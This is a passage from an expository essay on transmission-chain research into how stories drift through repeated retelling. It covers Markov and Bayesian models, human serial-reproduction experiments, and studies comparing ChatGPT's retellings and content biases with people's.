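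More generally, if the two probabilities are *a* and *b*, the long-run share is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each retelling multiplies the remaining distance from it by 1 − *a* − *b*. The long-run share therefore depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, while their sum determines how quickly the share approaches it. A more careful reteller with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.005 would reach only 26% after ten retellings but would still end at 86%.

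The table gives the share of "acted at once" for different probabilities and seeds.

| Probability of each change | Seed text | After 1 | After 3 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to "acted at once", 0.05 back | Hesitated | 30% | 62% | 85% | 86% |
| 0.30 to "acted at once", 0.05 back | Acted at once | 95% | 90% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.10 in each direction | Hesitated | 10% | 24% | 45% | 50% |
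| 0.10 in each direction | Acted at once | 90% | 76% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.30 to "acted at once", never back | Hesitated | 30% | 66% | 97% | 100% |

If each retelling has a 0.10 probability of changing "hesitated" to "acted at once", and the same probability of changing it back, the chains end up evenly divided because the random changes favor neither version. But a researcher who started every chain from "hesitated" would see the bold version rise from 0% to 45% in ten retellings, and could easily mistake this for a drift toward heroism. The researcher could catch the mistake by also starting chains from "acted at once", because those lose the bold version at the same rate.

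Counting changes late in a chain can mislead in the opposite way. Once the share of chains with one version had settled at 86% (600 of 700), 30 chains switched in each direction, so a simple count would suggest no bias. The researcher has to divide each count by the number of chains that could have made that change. The rates are then 30 out of 100 toward the more common version and 30 out of 600 away from it, a sixfold difference.

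In the last row of the table, details can only be deleted. Suppose that when a reteller omits the hesitation, readers assume the driver acted at once, and that no later reteller adds a hesitation back. The share of chains that keep it after *n* retellings is then 0.70 to the power *n*, which falls to 3% after ten retellings and approaches zero. The chains therefore converge on a version without the hesitation, even if the reteller has no bias toward heroic versions and drops every detail with the same probability.

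A state that a chain can enter but never leave is called a sink, and a process may have several. If some retellers turned the hesitation into cowardice and others into courage, and nobody reversed either change, each chain would get stuck in one version or the other. The seed would then have a permanent effect, because a chain that began with a coward would always keep him.

Real stories are more complicated because the probabilities may depend on the rest of the text. For example, once the driver dives into the river in one version, later retellings may be less likely to keep a hesitation.

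### Learners who share the same expectations

The probabilities in the worked example were assumed. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derived such probabilities from what learners expect. They were studying how languages change through iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the one before, but their result applies to anything people infer from one another.

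Each learner receives some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced it, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. In the bus story, the data are the text of a retelling, and the hypothesis is a claim about what the driver did. Before reading, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability. After reading, the learner applies Bayes's rule, multiplying each prior by the probability of the text under that hypothesis and rescaling the results to add up to one. These updated probabilities are called the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that learners sample from the posterior, so a learner who thinks a hypothesis is 70% likely adopts it 70% of the time.

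They proved that under these conditions the share of learners who hold each hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw. The amount of information in each text affects the speed of convergence but not the final shares.

With suitable numbers, the worked example becomes a case of this theorem. Suppose that 65% of retellings make clear what the driver did and 35% leave it out, whichever version the teller believes. Readers believe a retelling that is clear. When the detail is left out, they rely on their prior, which we can suppose gives "acted at once" a probability of 6/7. A reader whose teller believed that the driver hesitated then comes to believe "acted at once" with probability 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30. The reverse change has probability 0.35 × 1/7 = 0.05. These are the same probabilities as before, and the long-run share of 86% is the readers' prior of 6/7.

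The crucial step in the proof is to show that beliefs that already match the prior will go on matching it. Imagine 700 tellers, 600 of whom believe that the driver acted at once. Each writes a text, and a new reader receives it. Now sort the texts into piles of identical ones. By Bayes's rule, the posterior for any text equals the share of its pile that came from tellers with each belief. When readers sample from their posteriors, they therefore recreate, on average, the mix of beliefs among the tellers in that pile. Adding up the piles gives 600 to 100 again. In symbols, with *h* for a hypothesis and *d* for a text:

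Σ P(*h*|*d*) P(*d*) = Σ P(*d*|*h*) P(*h*) = P(*h*)

Both sums run over all possible texts. The last equality holds because the probabilities of all the texts that a believer in *h* might write add up to one.

Chains reach this mix from any seed, provided learners can sometimes adopt a different hypothesis from the previous learner's. If every text were perfectly clear, this would never happen and the seed would last forever. Otherwise, the seed's influence fades because it enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

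The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. Every reader of a text that omits when the driver acted then decides that he or she acted at once, so the probability of switching to that version is 0.35 and the probability of switching back is zero. Eventually 100% of the chains have that version, instead of 86%. The same would happen if the prior for it were only 51%, so even a very slight shared expectation can lead every chain to the same version.

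Griffiths and Kalish found a milder form of this effect in a two-language example where speakers sometimes make errors. If the languages agree on half of all objects and speakers err 5% of the time, their formula gives the favoured language a long-run share of about 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%. The end of such a chain therefore shows which option learners favour, but not how strongly.

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, including limits of memory and knowledge from other areas of life, so a prior need not be innate or conscious. If a chain ended with a prompt rescuer, we couldn't tell from the result whether people find prompt rescuers easier to remember or have heard about more of them.

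### What carries over to a language model

The theorem assumes that all learners share the same prior. A chain that uses one unchanged model at every step meets this assumption better than a chain of people could, but it violates other assumptions of the theorem.

If the model retells the original story a hundred times, the retellings don't form a chain. The model works from the full source each time and doesn't learn from its earlier retellings, so losses don't build up. With the probabilities from the worked example, every retelling from the first to the hundredth has a 30% chance of losing the hesitation.

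If each retelling becomes the source for the next, there is a chain again, and fixed probabilities of change are enough to give it a long-run distribution. But that distribution need not match any prior. A model with the whole text in view could copy every word, and then every seed would be its own end point. If it drops the hesitation anyway, the reason may be a word limit or a request for a vivid story. The theorem also assumes that learners know how the previous learner produced the text. A model that takes an embellished version at face value violates that assumption, so the end of the chain may reflect the instructions as much as the model's expectations. (Researchers do use chains to estimate a model's priors, but they need tasks that leave it something to infer.)

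*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a proof by Ren and colleagues that the theorem holds for a language model if the model's use of the text in its context approximates Bayesian inference. That assumption seems reasonable when the context contains a few examples of a hidden rule, but much less convincing when the context already contains the whole story.

Guo and colleagues studied models that do learn between steps. They had two small models generate 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When its two probabilities add up to less than one, the two-version example cannot produce this rise and fall, because its average moves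 steadily toward the end point. Keeping only the 70% of passages that another model rated best at conveying their content prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not.

Access to the original can also change where a chain settles. Suppose that after each retelling in the worked example, someone compares the result with the original and restores a missing hesitation half the time. The share of "acted at once" after the next retelling is then half what it would have been, or 0.15 + 0.325*p*, and it settles at 22% instead of 86%.

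## Retelling experiments with people

Unlike a collector of legends, a researcher who runs a transmission chain has the seed text and every version that follows.

### Bartlett and "The War of the Ghosts"

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett made this method famous in *Remembering* (1932), where he called it serial reproduction. One person read a story twice, waited at least 15 minutes, and wrote it down from memory. The next person read that version and did the same.

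The best-known story that Bartlett asked people to retell was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story from the Pacific coast. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and a war party in a canoe invites them to join a raid. One refuses because he might be killed and his relatives don't know where he is. The other goes. During the fight, somebody calls out that this young man has been hit. He feels no pain, and he concludes that his companions are ghosts. He returns home and tells his story. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

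In one chain, the tenth version has no ghosts and nothing black. The man who joins the raid simply dies of a wound. The other man now refuses to go because his old mother at home depends on him.

Bartlett called this kind of change rationalisation. Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* as retellers inventing new causes for things they can't make sense of. The old mother also makes the story morally tidier, because a son's duty has replaced a fear of being killed. But one reteller could have invented her and the others kept her, so she is weak evidence of a general tendency.

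Bartlett's reporting makes it hard to conclude more. He printed chains of retellings as illustrations and described what he saw in them, without counting how often each change occurred or testing whether chance could explain it. He was also vague about his instructions, which matters because people who try to be accurate retell a story differently from people who try to entertain. The original story was so strange to English readers that almost any change would make it more ordinary. Bergman and Roediger (1999) did confirm the results of his companion experiments, in which the same person recalls a story several times.

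### Which content survives

Most later researchers divide the seed into propositions, small units of meaning such as "the driver threw a rope", and count how many remain after each retelling. This lets them compare retellings numerically, but it measures only loss. If someone retelling the bus story added a thank-you letter from the teenager, the count would stay the same.

Uneven losses can still push a story in one direction. Suppose a seed has equal numbers of good and bad events, and each retelling keeps 80% of the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones. After four retellings, 41% of the bad events and 24% of the good ones remain. Bad events now make up 63% of the story, although nobody has rewritten any events.

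Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) ran ten chains of four people to compare social information with other material. Stubbersfield (2022) reports in a review, *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, that participants passed on more of the social information, and more accurately. They passed on gossip no better than information about ordinary social interaction. If this holds for the bus story, people retelling it should keep the driver and passenger longer than the engine.

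Expectations about people also affect which details survive, though not always at once. Kashima (2000) found that people early in a chain were better at recalling details that contradicted a stereotype, but details that fitted it lasted better over the whole chain. An experiment that stopped after one retelling would therefore have suggested the opposite bias. Lyons and Kashima (2006) compared chains in which people were communicating with someone to chains in which they were only recalling the story. The bias toward stereotypes appeared only when people were communicating, perhaps because they relied on shared expectations to make themselves understood.

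In *The sky is falling* (2016), Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues passed a story with clearly positive, clearly negative and ambiguous events along 92 chains of four people. The negative events survived better than the positive ones, and participants increasingly gave the ambiguous events negative interpretations. The two tendencies were correlated. Raising participants' anxiety with videos did not strengthen the bias, although the researchers had expected anxious people to show more of it.

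Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a similar result by Moussaïd and colleagues, who passed information about a controversial topic along chains of people and found a shift toward negative statements. A shift like this might turn the bus driver's hesitation into cowardice, whereas a drift toward heroism would remove the hesitation.

Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, compared several kinds of content in a single retelling rather than a chain of retellings. They commissioned two creation myths of about 850 words each. 163 people in Britain and the United States heard both myths once, one in a high-prestige accent and the other in a low-prestige accent. After a five-minute memory game, the participants retold each myth aloud and recalled an average of 14.3% of its propositions.

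Biologically impossible events, such as a spider turning into another animal, had about 7.6 times the odds of recall. Information about survival raised the odds by a factor of about 1.9, and the speaker's prestige by only 1.16. Negative emotion and social information also improved recall, but positive emotion and moral content had no reliable effect.

Statements of cause and effect were not recalled better either. Berl and colleagues counted one as recalled only if the reteller kept a linking word such as "because", so people showed no special tendency to preserve causal links. Losing these links can distort accountability in a retelling. Still, all the measured influences together, including prestige and the participants' backgrounds, explained only about 11% of the variation in recall. Differences between individual people and individual propositions explained much more.

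### Hearing, remembering and passing on

Participants in an ordinary chain must read and retell the story they receive, whereas people outside the laboratory can ignore a story or keep it to themselves. Eriksson and Coultas (2014) therefore distinguished three phases in which a content bias can act: choosing to receive a story, encoding it in memory and retrieving it, and choosing to transmit it. Most chains test only the encoding and retrieval phase.

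Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015) tested how people choose, recall and pass on two kinds of urban legend, those about social matters and those about threats to survival. When participants ranked headlines by how much they wanted to read the stories, they favored neither kind. They recalled the social legends better as the stories passed from person to person, but were no more willing to pass them on. The experiment had no neutral stories, so both kinds may still be more attractive than ordinary news.

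Stubbersfield's review finds similar differences between phases for other content:

| Content | Choosing to hear | Remembering | Choosing to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusting | People pick headlines of more disgusting legends | It helped in one chain experiment but not in a later study in India | Americans preferred disgusting stories; Indians preferred happy and surprising ones |
| Negative | People show more interest in negative news | It usually lasts better than positive content | It depends on the audience |
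| Fits a stereotype | No direct test | Individuals tend to remember contradictions slightly better | It has an advantage when people are communicating |

The audience matters because telling a story also affects what others think of the teller. Fay and colleagues (2021) found that people favoured negative content only when the receiver was absent. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) found that people preferred to tell positive stories to strangers and negative ones only to friends.

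Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared retelling with sharing. He wrote three short stories, each in a neutral version and a version with one negative, threatening or disgusting detail. In one story, a disease breaks out in a hospital. It spreads by touch in the neutral version, while in the disgusting version the likely source is contaminated faeces in the toilets. Sixty chains of three people retold each version of each story, for a total of 1,080 participants. They passed on more of the story when it had the negative or the threatening detail, but the disgusting detail made no significant difference.

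Another 1,200 people read the stories and said whether they would share them online. Half imagined sharing anonymously and half imagined sharing with friends. Only the negative detail made people more willing to share, and it did so in both groups. The disgusting detail made people less willing to share anonymously. Overall, people said they would share only 27% of the time when anonymous and 18% of the time with friends.

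The results of the retelling experiment depended on what Acerbi counted. His main analysis covered everything in the story. When he looked only at whether the altered detail survived, the disgusting detail had an advantage and the threatening one did not. How well a striking detail survives can differ from how much it helps the rest of the story survive.

Retelling chains that don't rely on memory are a closer comparison to a language model that has the source in view. In one such experiment, by Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2018), people could change the story to make it more appealing to later readers. The researchers concluded that these deliberate changes also reflected cognitive biases, so keeping the text in view is not enough to prevent such biases.

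### Evidence on moral tidiness

The moral content in Berl and colleagues' myths was mostly prohibitions, which may be why people recalled so little of it. Berl's group cites an experiment by a group including Stubbersfield in which moral content had an advantage only when it described good acts.

In that experiment, ten chains of four people retold ten short vignettes. Each vignette had a moral version, in which someone deliberately did something good or bad, and a neutral version, in which the same outcome came about unintentionally. In one, a man called Nigel returns to find his bicycle tyre flat, either because somebody slashed it or because a small thorn punctured it. The moral versions survived no better overall than the neutral ones. However, people retold vignettes more faithfully when other readers had rated them as morally good. High ratings for moral badness had no such effect.

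The group then ran 12 chains of three people with new vignettes, some of which ended with a reward or punishment, and measured skin sweating as a sign of physical arousal. Moral goodness again predicted faithful retelling. Stronger arousal tended to go with less faithful retelling, but this effect was inconsistent and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for goodness. Earlier chains, by contrast, had found that highly emotional legends lasted better.

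Rewards and punishments did not make people retell a vignette more faithfully. If anything, people retold vignettes with these consequences less faithfully, but the difference was no longer significant when the group used a second coder's scores. This counts against the part of moral tidiness in which people get what they deserve. The evidence is indirect because the group measured whether retellers kept a consequence already in the story, not whether they added one to a story that lacked it.

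In a supplementary study, morally good content had no advantage when people recalled the vignettes individually. The researchers suggest that participants in the chains wanted to make a good impression on the next reader. Most participants in both experiments were women, and the average age in each was about 22.

The finding that good deeds survive retelling better doesn't necessarily conflict with Bebbington and colleagues' finding that negative events do, because a bad event need not involve a bad deed. In the bus story, the teenager in the water is a bad event, throwing the rope is a good deed, and skipping the engine check is a bad deed. If both findings applied, the danger and the rescue would outlast the skipped check, making the driver look better. Neither group tested such a combination.

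*The Disappearance of Moral Choice in Serially Reproduced Narratives* (Breithaupt, Gardner and colleagues, 2013) looked for changes in the plot. In the story, Jessica works at a university cash register and sees her friend Susan, who has little money, hide an apple in her bag. The story ends as Jessica starts to ring up the food, before she has decided whether to say anything. The researchers also wrote versions narrated by one of the two women.

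After one retelling, 23 of the 30 first-person versions (77%) still had an open ending, compared with 40% of the third-person versions. In more than half of the third-person versions, the reteller had decided that Jessica would let the theft go, and no reteller had her confront Susan.

These retellers answered a question that the source left open, which makes the story tidier in one way, but Susan keeps the apple and faces no punishment. The pilot study had only 45 retellings, 15 of them in the third person, so the percentages could easily change in a larger sample.

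### A bystander who does nothing

None of these experiments measured heroism, the drift toward one brave person who causes the outcome. The closest evidence comes from a second pilot study by Breithaupt, Gardner and colleagues. In its story, a student called Max is walking to a job interview when two children steal an old man's umbrella and throw it into a bush. Max is right behind the children, who don't notice him, and he could intervene.

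In 10 of 26 cases, Max's choice about whether to stop the children disappeared within five retellings. In one fifth-generation version, he sees two boys take the old man's backpack, keeps walking, and wonders what kind of place he has come to. If retelling made stories more heroic, Max should instead stop the children more often with each retelling. Other versions did become more one-sided, but the researchers left the counts for a later report, so we can't tell how often Max became a rescuer.

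Retellers may have left out Max's choice through ordinary forgetting. His chance to intervene depends largely on the final detail that he is behind the children, so a reteller who omits that detail may remove the choice unintentionally. The researchers did not compare the loss of this detail with the loss of equally minor ones. In another version, where the children kept the umbrella, 12 of 14 retellings preserved Max's chance to intervene, but these were first retellings, so the story had passed through fewer people's memories.

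### Stable feelings and changing facts

*Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* examined what happens to a story's emotional effect when its details disappear. The researchers wrote three stories, each with seven endings that ranged from unsurprising to very surprising. People retold them in chains of three, completing 285 chains, and other participants rated how surprising each version was on a scale from 0 to 7.

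The third retellings were 77% shorter than the originals and kept only five or six of the 20 to 24 details. About half preserved the key event at the end, another 19% preserved it partly, and 31% lost it altogether. Yet the original surprise ratings still correlated strongly with the ratings after three retellings. The correlations were 0.69, 0.86 and 0.93 for the three stories. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.)

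Every story could become one point more surprising without changing the ranking, so a high correlation alone would not rule out drift. The researchers therefore also compared average ratings. Surprise may have fallen by about 0.35 points in the first retelling and then stayed almost constant. The stories did not converge on a moderate level of surprise, and the mild ones did not become more dramatic.

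In one original story, a student named Robert finds a love letter from his teacher with the answers to an exam. By the end of one chain of retellings, Robert panics about a test he had forgotten, steals the answer sheet and cheats his way to an A. Readers found the retelling almost as surprising as the original, rating it 5.9 against 6.1, although responsibility had moved from the teacher to Robert. A retelling can therefore feel faithful and contain an accountability distortion.

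Breithaupt, Li and colleagues suggest that people try to surprise the next reader as much as the story surprised them, and may invent a new event to do so. The evidence for this is weaker among stories that lost the key event, where the correlations fell to 0.46, 0.15 and 0.43 and the differences between mild and surprising versions became much smaller. Most of the emotional effect therefore seems to last because retellers keep the event that caused it.

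Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke (2022), in *Serial reproduction of narratives preserves emotional appraisals*, collected 19,086 retellings from 12,840 participants and found that happy and sad stories largely kept their emotional intensity. In one seed story, a lonely student has had her computer stolen. In a mildly happy version the weather then improves, and in a happier one she falls in love. Readers rated these versions 2.64 and 5.26 out of 7 for happiness. If people generally wanted an emotional payoff, they should have made the milder version considerably happier as they retold it.

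In the same project, embarrassment also lasted well, but disgust and risk did not. In *Quantifying the retention of emotions across story retellings*, He, Breithaupt and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion with a language model they had trained to recognise emotions. They analysed 25,728 retellings from the project, including some that the earlier analysis had left out. The average length fell from 183 words in the seed stories to 50 in the third retellings.

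These results are evidence against a general drift toward happier endings, at least over three retellings. But they don't directly test whether retellings add an emotional payoff by resolving tension. A sad story can gain a lesson or a reconciliation without becoming much happier, and the ratings might not reflect that change.

People seem to put hopeful endings on their own memories. In *Potentially therapeutic effects of telling and retelling meaningful life stories* (2025), Otenen, Cao and colleagues asked people to write about a meaningful event in their lives and then retell it a few days later. Among the 229 participants analysed, stories became more positive toward the end, even in the first telling, and this rise was steeper than in a comparison set of happy and sad stories. The overall positivity of the wording did not differ significantly between the two tellings. The researchers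 report that both positive and negative emotions weakened on retelling, although outside readers saw no significant change in happiness or sadness.

### Short chains, few stories and conflicting results

Chains of three or four people are too short to show where a story eventually settles. They can also miss a small bias. In the earlier example, each retelling adds an average of 0.1 points of heroism with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the expected drift after four retellings is 0.4 points. The average of ten chains has a standard error of 0.32 points, nearly as large as the drift. With 92 chains, the number Bebbington and colleagues used, the standard error falls to 0.10.

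Running more chains does not make up for using few stories. Acerbi used one story for each content bias, and the negative version differed more from its neutral counterpart than the other two did from theirs, so its advantage could reflect a stronger manipulation. Berl and colleagues used two myths, one of which has spiders turning into other animals four times in a row. That repetition may have made the transformations easier to remember, even if people do not generally remember impossible events better.

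Many of these participants were also online workers in Britain and the United States, paid for a few minutes of their time. They typically didn't know who would read their version, and little depended on its accuracy. Someone who tells a friend about a bus accident has a relationship to protect, and the friend may ask questions or have heard about the accident from somebody else.

The results of these experiments are difficult to combine. Disgusting content, for example, had an advantage in some experiments but not in others. Some of these findings are still compatible, because the researchers measured different things. People may remember, for instance, that the infection came from a hospital toilet but describe it so briefly that the next reader is no longer disgusted.

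## Experiments that give models and people the same stories to retell

In 2023 and 2024, two research groups published experiments in which ChatGPT retold stories that people had retold in earlier studies. Both groups used an early version they call ChatGPT-3, which is several generations behind the models of 2026, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. They are still the closest comparison of people and a model retelling the same stories.

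### Five human experiments repeated with ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT the materials from five human experiments on content bias. They asked for a shorter summary of each story and allowed ChatGPT to omit information. They then gave ChatGPT its own summary with the same prompt, and repeated this once to make a chain of three steps. They ran five chains for each story.

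Four of the five human experiments came from Kashima, Bebbington et al., Mesoudi et al., and Berl et al. The fifth, by Blaine and Boyer (2018), was about warnings in consumer reports. Acerbi and Stubbersfield predicted that ChatGPT would favour the same content as people, and it did in all five.

| Source of the material | What ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashima | Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 0.058 |
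| Bebbington and colleagues | Negative events | Positive events | 0.117 |
| Bebbington and colleagues | Negative readings of ambiguous events | Other readings | 0.183 |
| Mesoudi and colleagues | Social information | Non-social information | 0.321 |
| Blaine and Boyer | Warnings of danger | Other statements | 0.523 |
| Berl and colleagues | Social, negative and biologically impossible content | Other kinds of content | 0.076 |

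Each coefficient is a difference between two proportions, averaged over the steps of the chains. If ChatGPT kept 30% of the positive events and 41.7% of the negative ones, the coefficient would be 0.117. The coefficient doesn't measure how much the gap grows with each retelling.

The story from Bebbington and colleagues follows a young woman called Sarah on a flight. It has eight positive and eight negative events, so the gap of 0.117 amounts to about one extra negative event. The stereotype effect is half as large, or about one detail in 17. In the stereotype story, a couple prepare a dinner for the husband's employer. The wife's promise to cook fits the stereotype, and her afternoon of drinking with friends while her husband whips the cream contradicts it.

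The largest coefficient comes from a task in which ChatGPT selected statements instead of retelling a story. According to Acerbi and Stubbersfield's supplement, ChatGPT read a report on a product, such as a running shoe, and chose which statements a friend most needed to hear before buying it. It picked seven of the eight statements, then six of those seven, and so on down to three. Two of the eight warned of danger (the shoe's strap can cause sprained ankles), two were merely negative (the fabric may smell), and four were neutral.

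We can work out from this how often ChatGPT kept the warnings. Over the five steps it had to keep five statements on average. Let *n* be the share of neutral statements it kept. Merely negative statements had an advantage of 0.070 over neutral ones, and if 0.523 is likewise the advantage of warnings over neutral statements, then:

2(*n* + 0.523) + 2(*n* + 0.070) + 4*n* = 5

This gives *n* = 0.477, so ChatGPT apparently kept every warning (a share of 1.00). That seems sensible when advising a friend who is about to buy something, and it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would treat danger in a story.

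The experiment with creation myths has a different problem. Acerbi and Stubbersfield combined the three kinds of content that they expected ChatGPT to favour and compared them with everything else, including moral content, positive emotion and information about survival. A coefficient of 0.076 for the whole group doesn't show how any one kind fared. (Berl and colleagues had found that people recalled survival information unusually well, so it is odd to find it on the losing side.)

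### Where ChatGPT differed from people

ChatGPT kept gossip better than other social information, unlike the people studied by Mesoudi and colleagues. The gossip was that a student called Nancy was pregnant by her married professor, who now refused to see her. ChatGPT's better retention of gossip explains most of its overall preference for social content. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model may favour emotional social information, especially if it is negative.

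The two experiments differed slightly, though. Mesoudi and colleagues sent each kind of material down its own chain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield joined the four passages into one story, so keeping more of one passage in a summary left less room for the others. The first passage, about forest fires in Colorado, has almost nothing to do with Nancy, so even an editor with no interest in gossip might cut it.

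ChatGPT also favoured details that fit gender stereotypes from the first step, whereas people in Kashima's chains favoured them only in later steps. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think this is because people's biases can arise in attention, memory or communication, while a model's can come only from its training text. But they used one prompt for all the stories and didn't test how its wording affected the results.

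Most of the change in the text came in the first step, as in the human experiments. After that, ChatGPT repeated a broadly stable version, so a single summary is enough to show these biases. All five chains for a story started from the same seed, so the stability is not evidence of an attractor.

Running five chains doesn't make up for the small number of stories, especially since ChatGPT gave much the same output each time. In Sarah's story, for example, some of the negative events matter more to the plot than the money she finds on the ground, which leads to nothing. Her broken seatbelt gets her a new seat in business class, and her neighbour's cold leads her to ask for another move, which the flight attendant refuses. People and ChatGPT may both have kept these events because they hold the story together.

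*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of methods in the field, argues from these results that the biases psychologists found in the laboratory must also be present in real-world culture, since models learn from text that people put on the internet. This inference is plausible for gender stereotypes, which are easy to find in ordinary text, but weaker where the story or the task could have produced the same preference.

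### The same 116 stories, retold by people and by ChatGPT

In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) used many more stories, taking 116 from their earlier project on happy and sad stories. Each was roughly 120 to 160 words long. The writers had avoided emotion words such as "happy", so the mood had to come from the events. In the human chains, three people in turn read a story for at least 40 seconds and then, on the next page, retold it for someone else in their own words. ChatGPT received the same instructions, with separate accounts so it could not access earlier versions.

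The researchers measured change with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. At every step, 55 to 60% of the concepts in a human retelling had not appeared in the previous version. ChatGPT condensed the story sharply in its first retelling, more than people did, and then changed little except to swap in synonyms. Breithaupt and colleagues compare this repetition to a broken record. People kept shortening the story, and their versions varied far more in length.

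A retelling can add a new concept without adding a new event. Changing an apple to "fruit" counts as new, for example, although the researchers found the same pattern when they counted broader categories. A more serious problem is that people had to work from memory while ChatGPT had the text in its prompt. Some of the apparent human inventiveness may be people filling gaps in their memory, and the experiment can't distinguish this from invention.

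People also used more verbs, adverbs and pronouns, while ChatGPT used more nouns, adjectives and prepositions, and more words that people typically learn later in life. Negations such as "not" made up 1.01% of the words in the human retellings and 0.47% in ChatGPT's. Both used more negations in sad stories than in happy ones. A low rate of negation could matter for faithfulness because people often need a negation to describe an omission or a refusal. But the rate alone doesn't show that ChatGPT lost any facts, since a writer can also say that a driver "skipped" the engine check.

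Readers then rated how happy and how sad each version was, how easily they could picture it, and how much it affected them. All four ratings barely changed over the three retellings. The group had already found this stability in people's retellings, and ChatGPT's showed it too.

### The lonely neighbour

One of the 116 stories shows what those ratings can miss. The narrator describes an older man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild. Both have health problems, but she "insists that she's needed elsewhere" and rarely spends time with him. Whenever the narrator's household is out in the yard, he comes over to talk politics. They listen, then tell him they have work to do. He "never gets the hint that we're not interested", goes home, and watches at the window for his next chance.

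In the original, the man is alone partly because his neighbours avoid him, using work as an excuse. In ChatGPT's first retelling, they "listen kindly but politely decline due to work", and by the third they "decline due to work". Work has become the actual reason he is alone, which is an accountability distortion. The sentence that showed work was an excuse contained two negations, and both are gone. The narrator, who was one of the people making excuses, also no longer says "we".

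ChatGPT treated the wife in the same way. The original leaves some doubt about whether she has to be away so much, since she "insists" on it. In all three retellings, she is just caring for the grandchild.

The human chain strayed much further from the source. The first reteller left out the neighbours and gave the political opinions to the couple. The second wrote that the wife "does her best" to see both her husband and her grandson, who is now ill, but that she and her husband argue about politics. In the third version the couple fight, which nobody does in the original, and the wife prefers to be with the boy.

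Both chains of retelling changed the story in a way that excused a character. ChatGPT removed the neighbours' real motive, and the human retellers invented a quarrel that gave the wife a better reason to stay away. ChatGPT's change is harder to detect, because a coder with a checklist would still find the older man, the absent wife, the grandchild, the politics and the window, and a reader would find the story about as sad as before. However, Breithaupt and colleagues chose this story as an illustration and did not count how often such changes occurred in the other 115.

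### What these results imply for the three predictions

ChatGPT's preference for negative content doesn't fit a drift toward consolation. If it had been steering stories toward emotional payoff, it should have kept Sarah's upgrade and her successful dash to the gate rather than the broken seatbelt and the man with the cold. It should also have interpreted ambiguous events positively, such as when Sarah sees a young man take an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. ChatGPT mostly interpreted such events negatively.

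However, a redemptive story needs something bad to recover from, so a reteller who wanted a happy ending would keep some of the trouble. The best place to look for this preference is therefore the ending. Sarah's story closes with her surprise at the quality of the service, one of the eight ambiguous events, and such a reteller would turn it into a compliment. Acerbi and Stubbersfield report only the combined result for all eight events, but they have made their coding public, so it should be possible to check how the ending was retold.

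The happiness ratings also count against a general drift toward consolation, and equally against a strong drift toward gloom. The latter seems to contradict the finding that ChatGPT favours negative events. Breithaupt and colleagues point out that the earlier study measured only how much of the original survived, whereas their own readers judged the whole text, including anything new. People and ChatGPT might keep more of the bad events while adding other material that restores the mood. This explanation fits people better than ChatGPT, which added little after its first retelling. A simpler explanation may be that the stories differed. Sarah's flight has equal numbers of good and bad events, so a reteller can change the balance by dropping a few. Dropping events from a short story written to be happy throughout would change its mood much less.

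The evidence that ChatGPT makes stories morally tidier is suggestive but thin. Turning the young man at the airport into a thief makes blame clear, and the neighbours' honest excuse gives them a single motive instead of a mixed one. Neither study tested whether ChatGPT gives characters what they deserve. One of the creation myths would have allowed such a test, since in it a bird eats a lazy crab "because the lazy are always punished for their carelessness", but the main analysis combines moral statements with several other kinds of statement.

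Neither study measured heroism. Measuring it would have required a seed text with a hesitant rescuer and a way to score who gets the credit.

The prompts limit what we can conclude from these experiments. Acerbi and Stubbersfield say theirs produces a "mostly subtractive transformation". A model asked to shorten the bus story could easily cut the driver's hesitation, the passenger or the inquiry's finding, and so make the driver more heroic, but it is much less likely to add a letter of thanks or a dismissal. Such a prompt could therefore reveal a drift toward heroism but not most forms of emotional payoff, so the absence of those payoffs is weak evidence against the prediction that models add them. Breithaupt and colleagues did not ask for a shorter text, but ChatGPT produced one anyway. In chains of model retellings, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* found that open-ended instructions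 pulled texts toward attractors more strongly than constrained ones did, so experiments that ask for brevity may also understate the drift.

### No reruns on the models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026 and published the results. In July 2025 Acerbi and Stubbersfield were still presenting their ChatGPT-3 results at a conference. In 2023 they expected later models to keep most of these biases, because developers train them on similar text and have little reason to see a preference for social or negative content as harmful.

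This may be wrong for negative content. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that chains of a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, muted emotion, most of all morally charged negative emotion. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists judged summaries that models including Qwen-7B and Llama-3B wrote of life-story interviews, and repeatedly commented that the models omitted or glossed over weighty emotional events. One woman had talked in depth about being molested as a child, but the summary did not mention it. The researchers suspect that safety training may be responsible. Neither study had people retell the same texts, so we don't know whether they would have done the same.

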